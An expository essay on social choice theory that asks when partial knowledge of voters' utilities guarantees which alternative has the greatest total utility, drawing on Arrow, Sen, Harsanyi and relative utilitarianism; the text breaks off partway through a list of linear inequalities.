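# Guaranteed welfare winners: when incomplete information about voters' utilities settles which alternative has the greatest total utility

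## Utilities, rankings and the question of a guaranteed winner

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. When the field began in the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet looked to majority voting, while Jeremy Bentham wanted the choice that produces the most happiness in total. The modern form of Bentham's answer is to add up everyone's utility for each alternative and choose the alternative with the greatest sum. This rule is hard to apply because people's utilities are hardly ever known. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, holds that nobody can realise the utilitarian ideal without complete knowledge of everyone's utility function and a clear way to compare utilities between people.

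That may be too pessimistic if the aim is only to find the best alternative. A person can often tell which of three parcels is the heaviest without knowing what any of them weighs. Similarly, incomplete information about voters' utilities might be enough to determine which alternative has the greatest total utility. The problem is to work out how much information is enough.

### Voters, utilities and the sum

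Suppose there are n voters and a finite list of alternatives, which may be candidates, policies or dates for a meeting. Voter i has a utility function uᵢ, which assigns to each alternative a number for how good that alternative is for the voter. Voter i prefers x to y exactly when uᵢ(x) is greater than uᵢ(y). A utility profile is a list of utility functions, one for each voter. The social welfare of x is the sum

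W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x).

Adding utilities makes sense only if a unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it. This requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement comparing one person's utility level or gain with another's. The following example assumes, for now, that such comparisons can be made. Three voters must choose between x and y.

| Voter | Utility of x | Utility of y | Gain from x rather than y |
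|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Sum | 13 | 18 | −5 |

Two of the three voters prefer x, so x wins a majority vote. But y has the greater total utility, with W(y) = 18 and W(x) = 13, because voter 3 would lose far more from x than the other two would gain. Pivato notes that a majority vote follows the median of the gains in the last column, which is +1, while the sum of utilities follows their mean, which is about −1.7. The two methods agree whenever the median and mean have the same sign.

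The disagreement arises because voters have unequal stakes. It cannot arise if each voter either approves of an alternative (utility 1) or does not (utility 0), since an alternative's total utility is then the number of voters who approve of it. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) records as folklore that, in this setting, an alternative has the greatest total utility if and only if no other alternative defeats it in a head-to-head majority vote.

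### What a ranking leaves out

If voter 3's utility for x in the table were 7 instead of 1, voter 3 would still prefer y. Every ballot would stay the same, and x would still win by two votes to one. But W(x) would be 19, against 18 for y. The same votes are therefore consistent with the majority's favourite having either the smaller or the greater total utility.

The votes here contain only ordinal information, which is the order in which each voter ranks the alternatives. They contain no cardinal information, which concerns the size of a voter's utility differences. Every utility function yields a ranking, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, a ranking does not determine a utility function. A voter with utilities 10, 9 and 0 for x, y and z submits the same ballot as a voter with utilities 10, 1 and 0, even though y is nearly as good as x for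 the first voter and nearly as bad as z for the second. An observer who has only the ranking cannot rule out any utilities that preserve its order.

Cardinal information can also be partial. An observer might know that a voter's gain from y to x is at least twice the gain from z to y, without knowing the exact ratio. Even if the observer knew the exact ratios between each voter's own utility differences, they could not compare differences across voters. For example, if one gap in voter 1's utilities is nine times another, the observer still cannot tell how either gap compares with any gap in voter 2's.

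Complete rankings are enough to determine whether one alternative Pareto-dominates another. An alternative x Pareto-dominates y if no voter prefers y to x and at least one prefers x to y. This means that uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every voter i, with strict inequality for at least one. The size of the differences doesn't matter, but a single voter who prefers y prevents x from dominating it. An alternative is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative Pareto-dominates it. In the three-voter table, voter 3 prefers y and the others prefer x, so neither alternative dominates the other and both are Pareto-optimal.

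### Why votes reveal so little

Voting systems mostly don't ask people for their utilities, and Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, give several reasons. People find it hard to construct a number for each alternative, and reporting precise numbers is a burden. Most people can put alternatives in order fairly easily. Observed choices also readily provide orderings, since someone who picks one film over another reveals which they prefer, but not by how much. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, add that even the voters themselves may not know their utilities. Pivato notes that any survey of utilities also seems open to strategic manipulation. A voter who exaggerates a strong preference pulls the sum towards the outcome they favour.

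Numerical ratings give more information than rankings and are better evidence of utilities, but they aren't utilities themselves. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, in which participants rated the candidates on various scales. One scale had the grades −1, 0 and 1, and another had 0, 1 and 2. These are the same scale shifted by one, so voters who simply reported their utilities would have used them identically. Participants used them differently, and the scales were not linearly equivalent, notably because negative grades had a symbolic force that affected some candidates more than others.

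The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely thought in 1977 that turnout could supply some of the missing information about intensity, because people with little at stake are less likely to vote. If voters 1 and 2 in the table stayed at home, the vote would indeed go to y. Manski (2024) is more cautious. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, he shows that with no restriction on how utilities are distributed in the population, majority voting and the utilitarian sum have no informative connection. In *Distortion in Online Voting*, Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) study elections in which candidates arrive one at a time. They note that rankings keep only the relative order of the candidates, so the winner may be far from the best one.

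### Compatible profiles and guaranteed winners

An observer with incomplete information cannot tell which utility profile is the true one. A profile is compatible if it agrees with everything the observer knows about the voters, and C is the set of all compatible profiles. If the observer knows only the voters' rankings, C contains every profile that produces those rankings. Further information, such as a common scale or a bound on some voter's strength of preference, removes profiles from C. Each profile u in C gives its own value of W(x).

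Four definitions follow:

- x is **guaranteed better** than y if W(x) > W(y) for every u in C.
- x is a **guaranteed winner** if it is guaranteed better than every other alternative.
- x is a **possible winner** if there is at least one u in C for which W(x) ≥ W(y) for every alternative y.
- There is **no guaranteed winner** if every alternative fails, in at least one compatible profile, to have a sum greater than all the others.

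The study of voting has the closely related concepts of possible and necessary winners, which Kathrin Konczak and Lang introduced in 2005. Lang's *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* surveys the work on them. In that setting, the observer knows the voting rule but only part of each voter's ranking. A candidate is a possible winner if they win under at least one completion of the rankings, and a necessary winner if they win under every completion. With guaranteed welfare winners, the observer may know the complete rankings but not the utilities behind them.

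An example from Lang shows how information narrows the possibilities. There are three candidates, a, b and c. Voter 1 reports only that a is best, voter 2 reports only a preference for b over a, and voter 3 ranks c first, then a, then b. Six sets of complete rankings fit these reports. In some of them a defeats both rivals head to head, in others c does, and in the rest nobody does. If voter 2 also reports a preference for a over c, only two of the six remain, and a defeats both rivals in each, so a is now a necessary winner rather than only a possible one. The same holds for utilities, where additional true information can create a guaranteed winner but cannot undo an existing guarantee.

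Writers differ in how they treat ties. Here, a guaranteed winner must have a strictly greater sum than every other alternative, whereas a possible winner may tie for first place. It follows that x is a guaranteed winner exactly when no other alternative is a possible winner. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) proves this for voting rules, and the result carries over to sums.

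The other convention concerns what a ranking implies. Here, a voter who ranks x above y has strictly greater utility for x. Boutilier and colleagues and *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) also allow the two utilities to be equal. The choice affects only borderline cases. If every voter ranks x above y, W(x) is greater than W(y) in all compatible profiles under the strict reading, but the looser reading also allows a profile in which every voter is indifferent between x and y and the sums are equal.

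### Why "guaranteed" is not a probability

A guarantee must hold in every profile that the evidence leaves open, however far-fetched. If y's total utility is at least as great as x's in even one such profile, x is not guaranteed to be better than y.

Manski's analysis of a referendum illustrates this. A population votes on whether to replace a status quo with a new policy. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everybody votes for whichever policy is better for them. Suppose the planner also knows that each person has utility 0.4 under the status quo, and that 70% vote for the new policy. Each supporter would get more than 0.4 and at most 1 from the new policy, while each opponent would get less than 0.4 and at least 0. The new policy's average utility must therefore lie above 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and below 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. (Manski works with average utility, which ranks alternatives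 just as the sum does when the population is fixed.) The status quo's average of 0.4 falls inside that interval, so neither policy is guaranteed to be better. A larger majority would not settle the matter in this setting, because the interval contains the status quo's average unless the vote is unanimous.

More than three quarters of the interval from 0.28 to 0.82 lies above 0.4, but concluding from this that the new policy is probably better requires an assumption about how likely the different values in the interval are. Neither the vote nor the known welfare of the status quo provides a basis for that assumption. Manski therefore treats a planner who is willing to assign such probabilities separately from one who finds no assignment credible.

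Work on voting is divided in the same way. Lang describes an alternative to the all-or-nothing notions, in which a candidate's winning probability is the proportion of completed rankings that make the candidate win. This gives each completion equal weight. With utilities, there are usually infinitely many compatible profiles, so one must choose how to weight them before computing a proportion.

The lack of a guarantee is therefore no evidence against an alternative. In the true profile, x may have the greatest sum by a wide margin even though nobody can establish it. A guarantee also depends on accurate information, and voters sometimes misreport even plain rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters using the Borda count, which awards points by rank, where one voter changes the winner by submitting a false order. If a ballot is false, the true profile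 may lie outside C, and then a guarantee derived from that ballot shows nothing about the true sums.

### Ten voters and three alternatives

Consider now a group of ten voters who rank three alternatives, x, y and z.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x | z | y |
| 4 | x | y | z |
| 1 | y | x | z |
| 1 | z | x | y |

Alternative x would easily win an election among these voters. Eight rank it first and the other two rank it second. In head-to-head votes, x beats both y and z by nine to one, while y and z tie at five each. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the Borda count gives x 18 points and y and z 6 each.

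Yet x does not Pareto-dominate either rival, because one voter prefers y to x and another prefers z to x. All three alternatives are Pareto-optimal, since each is some voter's first choice. Comparing the total utility of x with that of either rival therefore means weighing nine voters' gains against one voter's loss, and the rankings do not include the size of any gain or loss.

Whether x must have the greatest total utility depends on what else is known about the ten voters: whether their utilities share a common scale, how strongly each prefers one alternative to the next, and how one voter's gains compare with another's.

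## How a sum of utilities selects an alternative, and why one might add them

Which alternative has the greatest total utility depends on how one voter's gains compare with another's, because measuring just one voter's utilities in a different unit can change the result.

### Which changes of scale matter

Utility scales have arbitrary zero points and units, as temperature scales do. For example, 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, although the two scales have different zero points and different-sized degrees. We can use the first example to see which of these choices affect the sum. Its three voters had utilities of 6, 6 and 1 for x, and 5, 5 and 8 for y.

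| Change to the utilities | W(x) | W(y) | Greater sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 18 | y |
| Add 100 to voter 1's utilities | 113 | 118 | y |
| Multiply everyone's utilities by 10 | 130 | 180 | y |
| Multiply only voter 1's utilities by 10 | 67 | 63 | x |

Adding 100 to voter 1's utilities raises both sums equally, so y stays ahead by 5. Multiplying everyone's utilities by 10 widens the lead to 50. But if we multiply only voter 1's utilities by 10, that voter gains 10 from x. Together with voter 2's gain of 1, this outweighs voter 3's loss of 7, so x now has the greater sum. Any factor above 6 has the same effect.

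In general, suppose each voter's utilities change from uᵢ to aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ, where bᵢ is positive. The constants aᵢ cancel when one alternative's sum is subtracted from another's:

new W(x) − new W(y) = b₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + bₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)].

If every bᵢ is the same number, the difference keeps its sign and the winner stays the same. If the bᵢ differ, they act as weights on the voters, and whenever one voter prefers x and another prefers y, some positive weights put x ahead and others put y ahead. But if x Pareto-dominates y, no bracket is negative and at least one is positive, so x has the greater sum for any positive weights.

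Choosing by total utility doesn't require knowing which voters are better off than others. Adding 100 to voter 3's utilities turns the worst-off voter under x into the best-off, but y still wins by 5. The same addition changes the choice under maximin, the rule that picks the alternative whose worst-off voter has the greatest utility. Before the addition, the lowest utility is 1 under x and 5 under y, so maximin picks y. Afterward, it is 6 under x and 5 under y, so maximin picks x.

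If we replace the utilities 1, 5, 6 and 8 with 1, 5, 20 and 21 wherever they occur, every comparison of levels stays the same, both within and between voters, so maximin still picks y. But W(x) is now 41 and W(y) is 31, so x has the larger sum. Adding utilities therefore requires comparable utility differences, while maximin requires comparable levels.

Even a complete ranking of everyone's utility differences may not determine which alternative has the greatest total utility, because the total also depends on the relative sizes of those differences. Voter 3's loss from x exceeds each of the other voters' gains whether it is 7 or 1.5, but x has the smaller sum in the first case and the greater in the second. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, makes the general point that the utilitarian ranking can change when the numbers change, even if the order of the differences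 stays the same.

### Why cardinal utilities alone are not enough

Perhaps a group could avoid comparing people by learning more about each of them separately. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 rules this out for rankings. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual preferences over three or more alternatives into a social ranking, and imposed these conditions:

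- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters regard x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's ranking always becomes the social ranking.

No rule satisfies all of them if it uses only ordinal information and makes no interpersonal comparisons.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains when each voter's utilities are cardinal but their zero points and units are arbitrary. Independence lets the rule use only two numbers from each voter when comparing two alternatives, and a change of zero and unit can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order. For example, multiplying voter 1's utilities of 6 and 5 by 100 and subtracting 500 gives 100 and 0. The size of the gap means nothing on its own, so the rule can use only the voter's order of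 preference. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) observe in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that comparing one gain with another takes at least three measurements.

Making gains comparable between people removes the impossibility, since the sum then meets all of Arrow's conditions. Giving up independence also removes it. The Borda count violates independence because the difference in points between x and y depends on how many other alternatives a voter places between them.

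Baccelli draws attention to a less familiar way to rank alternatives without comparing the voters' units of utility. If utilities are positive and have a meaningful zero, one can use the product of the voters' utilities instead of the sum. The products for the three voters are 36 for x and 200 for y. Multiplying voter 1's utilities by 10 multiplies both products by 10, so y stays ahead. Ranking by the sum still requires comparable units.

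### Why comparable gains lead to a sum

If utility gains are comparable, a theorem that d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty gives a reason to add them rather than combine them in some other way. Among rules that rank at least three alternatives for every possible utility profile, ranking by the sum is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The first is independence, as in Arrow's theorem. The second, strong Pareto, places x above y whenever x Pareto-dominates y, and ranks them equally when everyone is indifferent. Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same when voters exchange utility functions. Invariance requires it to stay the same when we add a separate constant to each voter's utilities and multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number.

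An example with two people shows how the axioms lead to adding utilities. Independence and Pareto together make the names of the alternatives irrelevant, so one can compare lists of utilities directly. Take the lists (1, 5) and (2, 4), with Ann's utility first and Bob's second. By invariance, subtracting 1 from Ann's utilities and 4 from Bob's in both lists doesn't change how the lists compare. This leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in who gets what, so they tie by anonymity, and the original lists must tie too. Repeating such steps shows that any two lists with the same total tie.

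The lists (1, 7) and (2, 4) have unequal totals. Raising both numbers in the second list by 1 gives (3, 5), which Pareto-dominates (2, 4) and ties with (1, 7). The list with the greater total therefore wins.

One can object that the rule depends only on utilities and so excludes considerations such as rights. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend this restriction, known as welfarism, with Robert Goodin's argument that anyone who calls x better than y when x is better for nobody is recommending an empty gesture, and possibly a harmful one. On this view, liberty and autonomy matter because they contribute to well-being.

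The invariance axiom is harder to defend. It lets the ranking depend on gains but not on levels. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if levels are comparable and gains are not, two mild extra conditions produce leximin instead of a sum of utilities. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by looking at the next worst-off person, and so on. One condition prevents people who are indifferent between all the alternatives from affecting the ranking. The other rules out the mirror image of leximin, which favours the best-off.

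The theorem is therefore a good argument for adding utilities only if one has a reason to disregard their levels, such as being unable to compare levels between people. But d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that anyone who allows interpersonal comparisons would most naturally allow comparisons of both levels and differences, and then leximin and the sum both remain available. If zero also has a fixed meaning, such as a life neither good nor bad, a rule that Blackorby and Bossert describe is available too. It adds utilities but gives extra weight to those below zero.

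### Harsanyi's argument from risk

In 1955, John Harsanyi derived the sum in a different way, using people's preferences between lotteries, which give each alternative a stated probability. A person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory if one can assign a number to each alternative so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who supplied axioms for them in the 1940s. They measure strength of preference by the risks a person would accept. If Ann considers an apple as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, then her utility for an apple is 0.6 on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1.

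The theorem has three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory.
- The social ranking of lotteries also satisfies expected utility theory.
- **Ex ante Pareto:** a lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is socially at least as good, and it is socially better if it is also better for someone.

The social ranking therefore orders the alternatives by a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with positive weights. Harsanyi's original Pareto premise applied only when everyone is indifferent, so it allowed zero or negative weights.

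An example from *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the step from Pareto to a sum. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, and we can suppose that Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. On the social scale, bananas for both count as 1 and coconuts for both as 0. To find S, the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, we can compare two lotteries that depend on the toss of a fair coin.

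| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann: apple; Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut; Bob: coconut |
| Second | Ann: apple; Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut; Bob: strawberry |

In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By ex ante Pareto, the lotteries are equally good. Their expected social utilities must therefore be equal, so S is the social utility of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus that of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".

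Each of these involves only one person's interests. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, an apple for Ann is socially as good as a 60% chance of a banana for her, again by Pareto. Suppose the social utility is 0.7 when Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut. The apple is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the social utility is 0.3 when Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a banana, Bob's strawberry is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Hence S = 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, which is the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3.

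In the first lottery, Ann and Bob do well together or badly together, while in the second, one always does better than the other. Someone who values equality in itself may prefer the first, even though it gives neither person better chances. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists this among the reasons for rejecting ex ante Pareto.

Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If only one of two people can have an item, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But if the two outcomes are equally good, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is no better than either.

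Harsanyi defended the Pareto premise by arguing that social evaluation should depend only on the interests of individuals. Preferring the first lottery does not improve anyone's prospects. This position is coherent, but it will not persuade somebody who values equal outcomes or fair chances for their own sake, because that person already has a reason to reject one of the premises.

### Do von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare?

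Sen raised a different objection, which applies even if all the premises are true. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not measure that, because they describe preferences between gambles.

Suppose a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann and Bob each have 5 units of well-being, Harsanyi's sum is √5 + √5, or about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the sum is √10, or about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal outcome. Ranking outcomes by this sum is then a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.

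John Weymark made a related point in 1991. Expected utility theory starts from rankings of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of the utilities represents those rankings equally well. If one cubes everybody's utilities, for instance, adding the new numbers no longer gives the social ranking, so the additive form seems to result from a convenient choice of numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate this objection from Sen's and try to answer both.

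One argument for adding utilities starts with a classical utilitarian who has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks riskless alternatives by its sum. One assumption is that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities then gives the same ranking. If people's welfare can vary independently enough, the two sums can agree only if each person's welfare is their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with a new zero and unit. Any other observer who accepts Harsanyi's premises must therefore maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

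This meets Sen's demand for an independent notion of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin do not present it as an argument for becoming a utilitarian, and it cannot serve as one, because a prioritarian could reason the same way. They could start by ranking alternatives by the sum of the square roots of welfare, extend that ranking to lotteries, and conclude that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are rescaled square roots of welfare.

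Greaves questions whether Sen's objection has any substance. On Greaves's account, nothing before decision theory settled what it meant for one gain in a person's well-being to be twice another. Preferences between gambles supply one possible meaning, so Harsanyi did not confuse them with a quantity people already understood. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe rival methods, such as asking how many years in one state of health are worth one year in a better one. These methods may give different utilities and hence different sums. If Greaves is right that the meaning is unsettled, it may also be unsettled which alternative has the greatest total well-being.

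A more direct reply assumes that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it offers more expected well-being. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and well-being then differ at most in their zero and unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this assumption looks implausible at first, because it makes a coin toss between doubling all your well-being and losing it just as good as keeping what you have. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still found their defence of Harsanyi inadequate as an ethical argument.

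The dispute affects what counts as evidence about voters. Suppose a voter is indifferent between y and a lottery with a 60% chance of x and a 40% chance of z. Then y lies 60% of the way from z to x in the voter's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. We can infer the same about the voter's utilities in W only if they are also von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit.

### Equal totals and unequal shares

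Adding utilities ranks (1, 5) as just as good as (2, 4), even though (1, 5) is less equal. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge "a complete lack of concern for the distribution of utility levels" and trace it to the invariance axiom. Under that axiom, a rule cannot favour the worse-off because it has no information about who they are.

Utilitarians often reply that adding utilities still favours an equal distribution of money. If each person's utility is the square root of their income, splitting an income of 100 equally between Ann and Bob gives a total utility of about 14.1, while giving it all to Ann gives 10. An extra unit of money adds more to the utility of someone who has little, so the sum favours equal incomes for people who are otherwise alike.

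But people are not always alike. Suppose an illness means that Bob gets half as much utility as Ann from any given income. The greatest total now comes from giving Ann 80 and Bob 20, which leaves Ann with a utility of about 8.9 and Bob with about 2.2. Bob receives less money because he benefits less from it. The argument from diminishing returns does not justify a more equal split here, so a utilitarian must either accept the result or find some fault in the measure of utility.

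Harsanyi's theorem limits how one can give priority to the worse-off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that, under its premises and an assumption of impartiality, the right attitude to inequality must match the right attitude to risk. If a moderate amount of well-being is better for a person than an even chance of double or nothing, then it is also better for two people to have that amount each than for one to have double and the other nothing. If the gamble is just as good for the person as the moderate amount, then the unequal outcome is just as good as the equal one. So someone who accepts these assumptions cannot favour equality between people while being neutral about risks to each person's well-being.

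Rules that protect the worst-off also have drawbacks. Under leximin, a loss of 0.1 to the worst-off person outweighs a gain of 50 to each of a million others. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this kind of priority "extremist". Their analysis leaves a choice between a rule that doesn't take levels into account and one that doesn't take the size or number of gains into account, at least if only one kind of comparison between people's utilities is possible.

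### What fixes the weights

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 came from assumptions about the social ranking, not from Ann's or Bob's preferences. Harsanyi's premises allow any positive weights, and changing the weights can change the winner. Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi, accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

An impartiality principle can make the weights equal. Suppose that exchanging two people's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse. If Ann has level p and Bob has level q, this is then as good as Ann having q and Bob having p, so

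u_Ann(p) + u_Bob(q) = u_Ann(q) + u_Bob(p).

Rearranging gives u_Ann(p) − u_Ann(q) = u_Bob(p) − u_Bob(q), so a move from q to p counts equally whoever makes it. But the principle, and therefore this argument for equal weights, assumes that one can tell when Ann and Bob are at the same level. Calculating a sum does not require that comparison.

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed another basis for comparison, which is that the smallest improvement a person can notice should count the same for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) develop this idea in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. If Ann notices only changes of more than 10 units on her utility scale, and Bob notices only changes of more than 2 units on his, then Ann's utilities get a weight of 1/10 and Bob's get 1/2. A gain of 20 units then counts as 2 for Ann and 10 for Bob.

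Argenziano and Gilboa support the proposal with the case of two colleagues who both want the only reserved parking space next to their building. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk. Most people would give the space to Jim because crossing the campus is harder for him, and counting noticeable differences gives the same answer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out the drawback that a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same improvement in circumstances. It is not obvious that finer perception should give someone a larger claim. Bob could also pretend to find walking difficult, but Argenziano and Gilboa set aside the problem of false reports.

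### Normalising every voter's scale

A simpler way to fix the weights is to give every voter's utilities the same range. On the unit-range scale, each voter's worst alternative has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. The utility of any alternative x becomes

sᵢ(x) = [uᵢ(x) − lowest uᵢ] / [highest uᵢ − lowest uᵢ].

Adding these normalised utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens published its first axiomatic foundation in 1999. The zero and unit of the voter's original utility scale do not affect sᵢ(x), because any change to them cancels out.

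The ethical case is that every voter's full range of preference should have equal weight, so that no voter can dominate the sum merely by having a larger capacity for satisfaction. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on an ethical principle, not on scientific proof, and the same can be said of relative utilitarianism.

Adding one premise turns Harsanyi's weighted sum into relative utilitarianism. Suppose Ann prefers one of two lotteries, Bob prefers the other equally strongly on the unit-range scale, and everyone else is indifferent between them. The premise is that impartiality then requires a tie. Ann's and Bob's weights on that scale must therefore be equal, and if such a conflict exists for each pair of voters, all the weights are equal. But the premise already assumes that equal distances on the unit-range scale deserve equal weight,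 which a critic would dispute.

The parking case shows why someone might dispute normalisation. If the only alternatives are to give the space to Jim or to Bob, each man has utility 1 for getting it and 0 for not getting it, so the normalised sums tie however much harder the walk is for Jim. A defender can answer that public decisions should not depend on judgements about who feels more strongly. That answer is more attractive when feelings are hard to verify than when one person's greater need is obvious, for example because he is in a wheelchair.

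Critics can also object that the winner may depend on an alternative nobody wants. When only x and y are available, voters 1 and 2 in the first example have normalised utilities of 1 for x and 0 for y, while voter 3 has the reverse. So x wins by 2 to 1, just as in a majority vote. Suppose a third alternative, z, then becomes available and gives all three voters an original utility of 0.

| Voter | Normalised x | Normalised y | Normalised z |
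|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.125 | 2.67 | 0 |

Adding z makes y the winner, even though everyone ranks z last. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the only one of Arrow's conditions that relative utilitarianism does not satisfy.

Dhillon and Mertens took their result to refute the claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons. Baccelli partly disagrees. Relative utilitarianism compares voters by using the third alternative as a reference point, even though it does not start from comparable utilities. In the table, including z shows that x and y are close together for voters 1 and 2 and far apart for voter 3, relative to each voter's range. This comparison is useful if z is a reasonable common reference point, but misleading if z is a disaster for one voter and only a slight disappointment for another.

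One could calculate each voter's range over a larger set of alternatives than those on the ballot, so that adding or removing a candidate would not change the scale. Somebody would then have to decide which alternatives belong in that set, and that decision could determine the winner.

An observer can adopt normalisation as an ethical rule about what W should measure, and no fact about the voters' feelings can prove that choice wrong. But if the observer uses it to estimate how much each voter stands to gain, they are making a factual assumption, and any guarantee derived from the scale, such as those worked out below for a common scale, is only as reliable as that assumption.

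## A general test for a guaranteed winner

Once an observer has decided what W measures, checking for a guarantee is a matter of calculation. There may be infinitely many compatible profiles, but to find out whether x is guaranteed better than y, the observer needs only the one that is least favourable to x. Define x's minimum lead over y as

L(x, y) = the minimum of W(x) − W(y) over all profiles in C.

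Provided that a minimum exists, x is guaranteed better than y exactly when L(x, y) > 0. If L(x, y) is positive, x has the greater sum in the worst case and therefore in every case. If it is zero or negative, the profile that produces the minimum is a counterexample.

In Manski's referendum, for example, both policies fail the test. The new policy's average utility can be about 0.12 below the status quo's or about 0.42 above it.

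The test is useful only if the evidence is consistent. Suppose a voter ranks x above y and y above z, and says both that the gap between x and y is at least twice the gap between y and z and that the gap between y and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y. No utility function fits the ranking and both statements, so C is empty. Any claim about every profile in an empty set is trivially true, so x and y would each count as guaranteed better than the other.

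Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Programming*, a review of methods for making decisions with incomplete information about values, describes two ways to deal with conflicting statements. An analyst can ask people to revise or withdraw some of them, or can show people what their earlier statements imply before they make a new one. Software can also find the smallest set of statements to delete to remove the conflict, but those may be the ones the person feels surest about.

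### One small problem for each voter

The difference between two sums is the sum of the voters' differences:

W(x) − W(y) = [u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + [uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)].

Often the observer has separate evidence about each voter, so that any utility function compatible with the evidence about voter 1 can occur alongside any that is compatible with the evidence about voter 2. Let Lᵢ(x, y) be the lowest value of uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) that the evidence about voter i allows. Then

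L(x, y) = L₁(x, y) + … + Lₙ(x, y).

No profile can give a total below the sum of the Lᵢ(x, y), because each voter contributes at least Lᵢ(x, y). The profile that combines every voter's worst case gives exactly this sum. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step to calculate how badly a choice based on rankings can turn out.

The problem doesn't split up in this way if some of the evidence concerns two voters at once. Suppose voter 1 would gain between 1 and 5 units from x rather than y, and voter 2 would lose between 1 and 5. Adding the separate minima gives a combined gain of 1 − 5 = −4. But if the observer also knows that voter 1's gain is at least twice voter 2's loss, the combined gain must be at least +1, reached when the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, a guarantee that the separate minima miss.

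Many kinds of evidence take the form of linear inequalities, in which utilities are only added, subtracted or multiplied by fixed numbers. Salo and Hämäläinen reproduce a list of such statements about the importance of different criteria in a decision. The same forms work for a voter's utilities:

- x is at least as good as y: u(x) ≥ u(y).
- x is better than y by at least a given amount: u(x) − u(y) ≥ 2.
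- x is worth at least a given multiple of y: u(x) ≥ 2u(y).
- The utility of x lies in an interval: 3 ≤ u(x) ≤ 5.
- One difference is at least as large as another: u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w).

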